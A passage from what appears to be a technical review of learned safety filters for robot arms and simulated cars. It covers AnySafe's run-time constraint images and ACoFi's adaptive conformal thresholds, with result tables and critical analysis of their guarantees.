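| None | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 85 / 0 / 15 | 62 / 0 / 38 |
| Switching, smooth margin | 0 / 90 / 10 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 95 / 5 | 0 / 62 / 38 |
| Barrier, classifier margin | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 85 / 15 | 0 / 62 / 38 |
| Barrier, smooth margin | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 60 / 40 | 0 / 20 / 80 |

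All three filters prevented every spill, although with 60 trials each, the true spill rate could be as high as about 5%. They differed in whether the robot finished its task. With the switching filter or the barrier filter with a classifier margin, the robot stalled when it would otherwise have spilled. Only the barrier filter with the smooth margin guided the arm to a safer grasp. Even with that filter, the arm stalled in 60% of trials from the mixed start, partly because the filter's corrections sometimes took it to positions the task policy had never learned to handle.

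In a separate test, the arm repeated a fixed diagonal lift that always spilled the sweets without a filter. LatentCBF blocked the upward part of the movement and let the bag slide along the table. When the critic had trained only on the safety policy's actions, the filtered arm moved erratically and spilled the sweets in 20% of trials.

### Changing the constraint at run time

A robot that sweeps objects across a table may have to keep them out of one area today and another tomorrow. An ordinary latent filter would need a separate classifier and critic for each area. In AnySafe, by Agrawal and colleagues, the user supplies an image of the situation to avoid, and a single critic estimates V(z; c), where c is the latent state of that image. The value has to be accurate for every pair of a current state and a forbidden one, which is a much larger set of inputs than current states alone.

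AnySafe needs a small additional network, the projector, because the world model's latent states do not reliably reflect how similar two situations are. For a simulated car, Agrawal and colleagues calculate a similarity score from the car's true positions in two images, then train the projector so that the similarity between its outputs for those images roughly matches the score.

They then choose how similar an image must be to count as a failure. A person, or in this case the simulator, labels pairs of images as similar if their positions are within 0.5 m of each other. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that the margin classifies a new similar pair as similar with at least 99.5% probability. With 999 similar pairs, the threshold would be the similarity of the 995th, counting from the most similar. This guarantee covers the margin but not the critic, and it limits only missed failures,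 so a threshold that counted every image as a failure would also satisfy it.

Agrawal and colleagues compared the critic with a grid solution for 50 different constraint images and ran the safety policy from 250 states in which the car could avoid failure. The fixed-constraint filters only had to handle one obstacle in the centre.

| Filter | Unsafe states judged safe | Failures avoided |
|---|---|---|
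| True state, fixed constraint | 3.0% | 96.0% |
| True state, any constraint | 5.0% | 98.8% |
| Images, fixed constraint, classifier margin | 4.1% | 90.8% |
| Images, fixed constraint, similarity margin | 8.0% | 90.4% |
| AnySafe | 8.2% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 48.0% | 83.6% |

AnySafe missed twice as many unsafe states as the image-based filter with a classifier. But a filter with a similarity margin and a single constraint missed almost as many as AnySafe, so most of the additional misses seem to come from the similarity margin and very few from handling many constraints.

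The critic must be trained on a wide range of constraints. When Agrawal and colleagues trained it on only nine typical constraints and used the nearest one at run time, it classified 22% of unsafe states as safe. The critic also needs the full latent state as input. When it received only the projector's outputs, the safety policy avoided failure in just half of the cases, because the projector keeps the car's position but drops its heading.

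The same critic works with different thresholds. With calibration for radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the car's closest approach to the forbidden position averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m. The safety policy still failed in 8% to 12% of runs, so the car sometimes came too close even though the average distances exceeded the radii.

On a real robot arm, Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 recordings in which a brush swept objects towards a forbidden area. With AnySafe, the objects were too close to that area in less than 2% of the states. Three filters, each trained for one area, did worse because many of the requested areas didn't match any of the three. In one demonstration, the user chose an area between two of the trained ones, and only AnySafe detected the danger.

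This flexibility requires more detailed labels. For the sweeping task, the projector learned from 300 recordings with the objects' positions marked, whereas a classifier needs only the labels "safe" or "failed". Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the user's image resembles something in the world model's training data, so a photograph of a new kind of accident might produce a meaningless value.

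### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

A threshold that works in testing may be too low once the robot's surroundings change. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, raise or lower it according to how well the critic has been predicting its own later estimates. Their method, ACoFi, does the following after each step:

1. It calculates the critic's training target for the action just taken, which is possible once the robot has observed the next state. The score S is the amount by which the critic's estimate exceeded this target, or zero if it didn't.
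2. It counts an error if S is larger than the current allowance, q.
3. It updates a working error rate, p, using a target rate p* and a step size λ:

   new p = p + λ(p* − error), where error is 1 or 0

4. It sets q so that a share 1 − p of all past scores are no larger than q.
5. It lets the task policy act only if the critic's estimate for its action is at least q + γε + (1−γ)ℓ(z).

With the paper's usual settings, p* = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers p by 0.04 and a step without an error raises it by 0.01. If there are 99 past scores, lowering p from 0.2 to 0.08 moves q from the 80th smallest score to the 92nd, so the filter becomes more cautious. When p gets close to zero, q becomes infinite and the safety policy takes over. When p rises above 1, q is zero.

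The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T steps,

share of errors = p* + (first p − last p) / (λT)

The working rate can't fall more than λ below zero, because once it is negative, q is infinite and no further errors are possible. If p starts at 0.2, the share of errors over T steps is at most 0.2 + 5/T, which is 25% over 100 steps and 20.5% over 1,000. The general theorem that Huriot and colleagues cite gives a looser 17/T because it also limits how far the share can fall below the target. The bound needs no assumption about the environment. Ordinary conformal prediction, as in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, works only if new hazards resemble the calibration data.

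However, an "error" here means only that the critic's estimate was higher than its own target. The robot can crash without any such error if the estimate and the target agree but are both wrong. Errors can also cluster when the robot is in danger, and a single bad step may be enough to cause a crash.

Huriot and colleagues also state that, in the long run, the learned value will stay above ε on at least a share 1 − p* of the task policy's steps. This doesn't follow from the theorem, which counts all steps, including those of the safety policy. In one of their tests, the task policy was in control for about 576 of 1,000 steps. A 20% error rate allows 200 errors, and if they all occurred while the task policy was in control, it would have errors on about 35% of its steps.

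The tests of ACoFi used a simulated car that had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. The critic had learned from a car with constant speed and exact steering, and some tests added large random changes to the speed, the steering, or both. The table gives averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps. Each cell shows the result with a fixed threshold, then with ACoFi.

| Conditions | Steps with a learned value below the limit | Steps under the safety policy |
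|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1.2 / 0.0 | 10.2 / 22.3 |
| Random speed | 3.8 / 2.0 | 13.9 / 22.2 |
| Random steering | 4.8 / 1.7 | 18.4 / 25.7 |
| Both | 3.4 / 2.4 | 18.2 / 25.7 |

In a harder task with a different car, fixed obstacles and movable cubes, the learned value fell below zero in 140 of 1,000 steps with a fixed threshold. ACoFi reduced this to 36 steps at a target error rate of 0.2 and 20 steps at 0.1. Both filters also greatly reduced the number of goals the car reached, from almost six per run without a filter to 1.2 with a fixed threshold and between 0.8 and 1.3 with ACoFi.

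These results are weaker evidence of safety than they look, because the counts come from the learned value rather than from collisions, so the correction is evaluated with the same critic it is meant to correct. ACoFi's threshold is also higher than the fixed one even when ACoFi has observed no errors. In the first test, γ was 0.98 and ε was 0.1, so at a margin of 10 the threshold was about 0.3 with q at zero. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a stricter threshold rather than from feedback. The tests don't include a higher fixed threshold, which would separate the two effects.

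The critic in the slippery-patch example from *When World Models Lie* was consistently wrong. ACoFi adjusted its threshold at run time but still let the car crash. After the car sped up, ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps, so the threshold didn't adapt. The estimate and the target both came from a critic trained without the patch, so both could be too high without raising the score.
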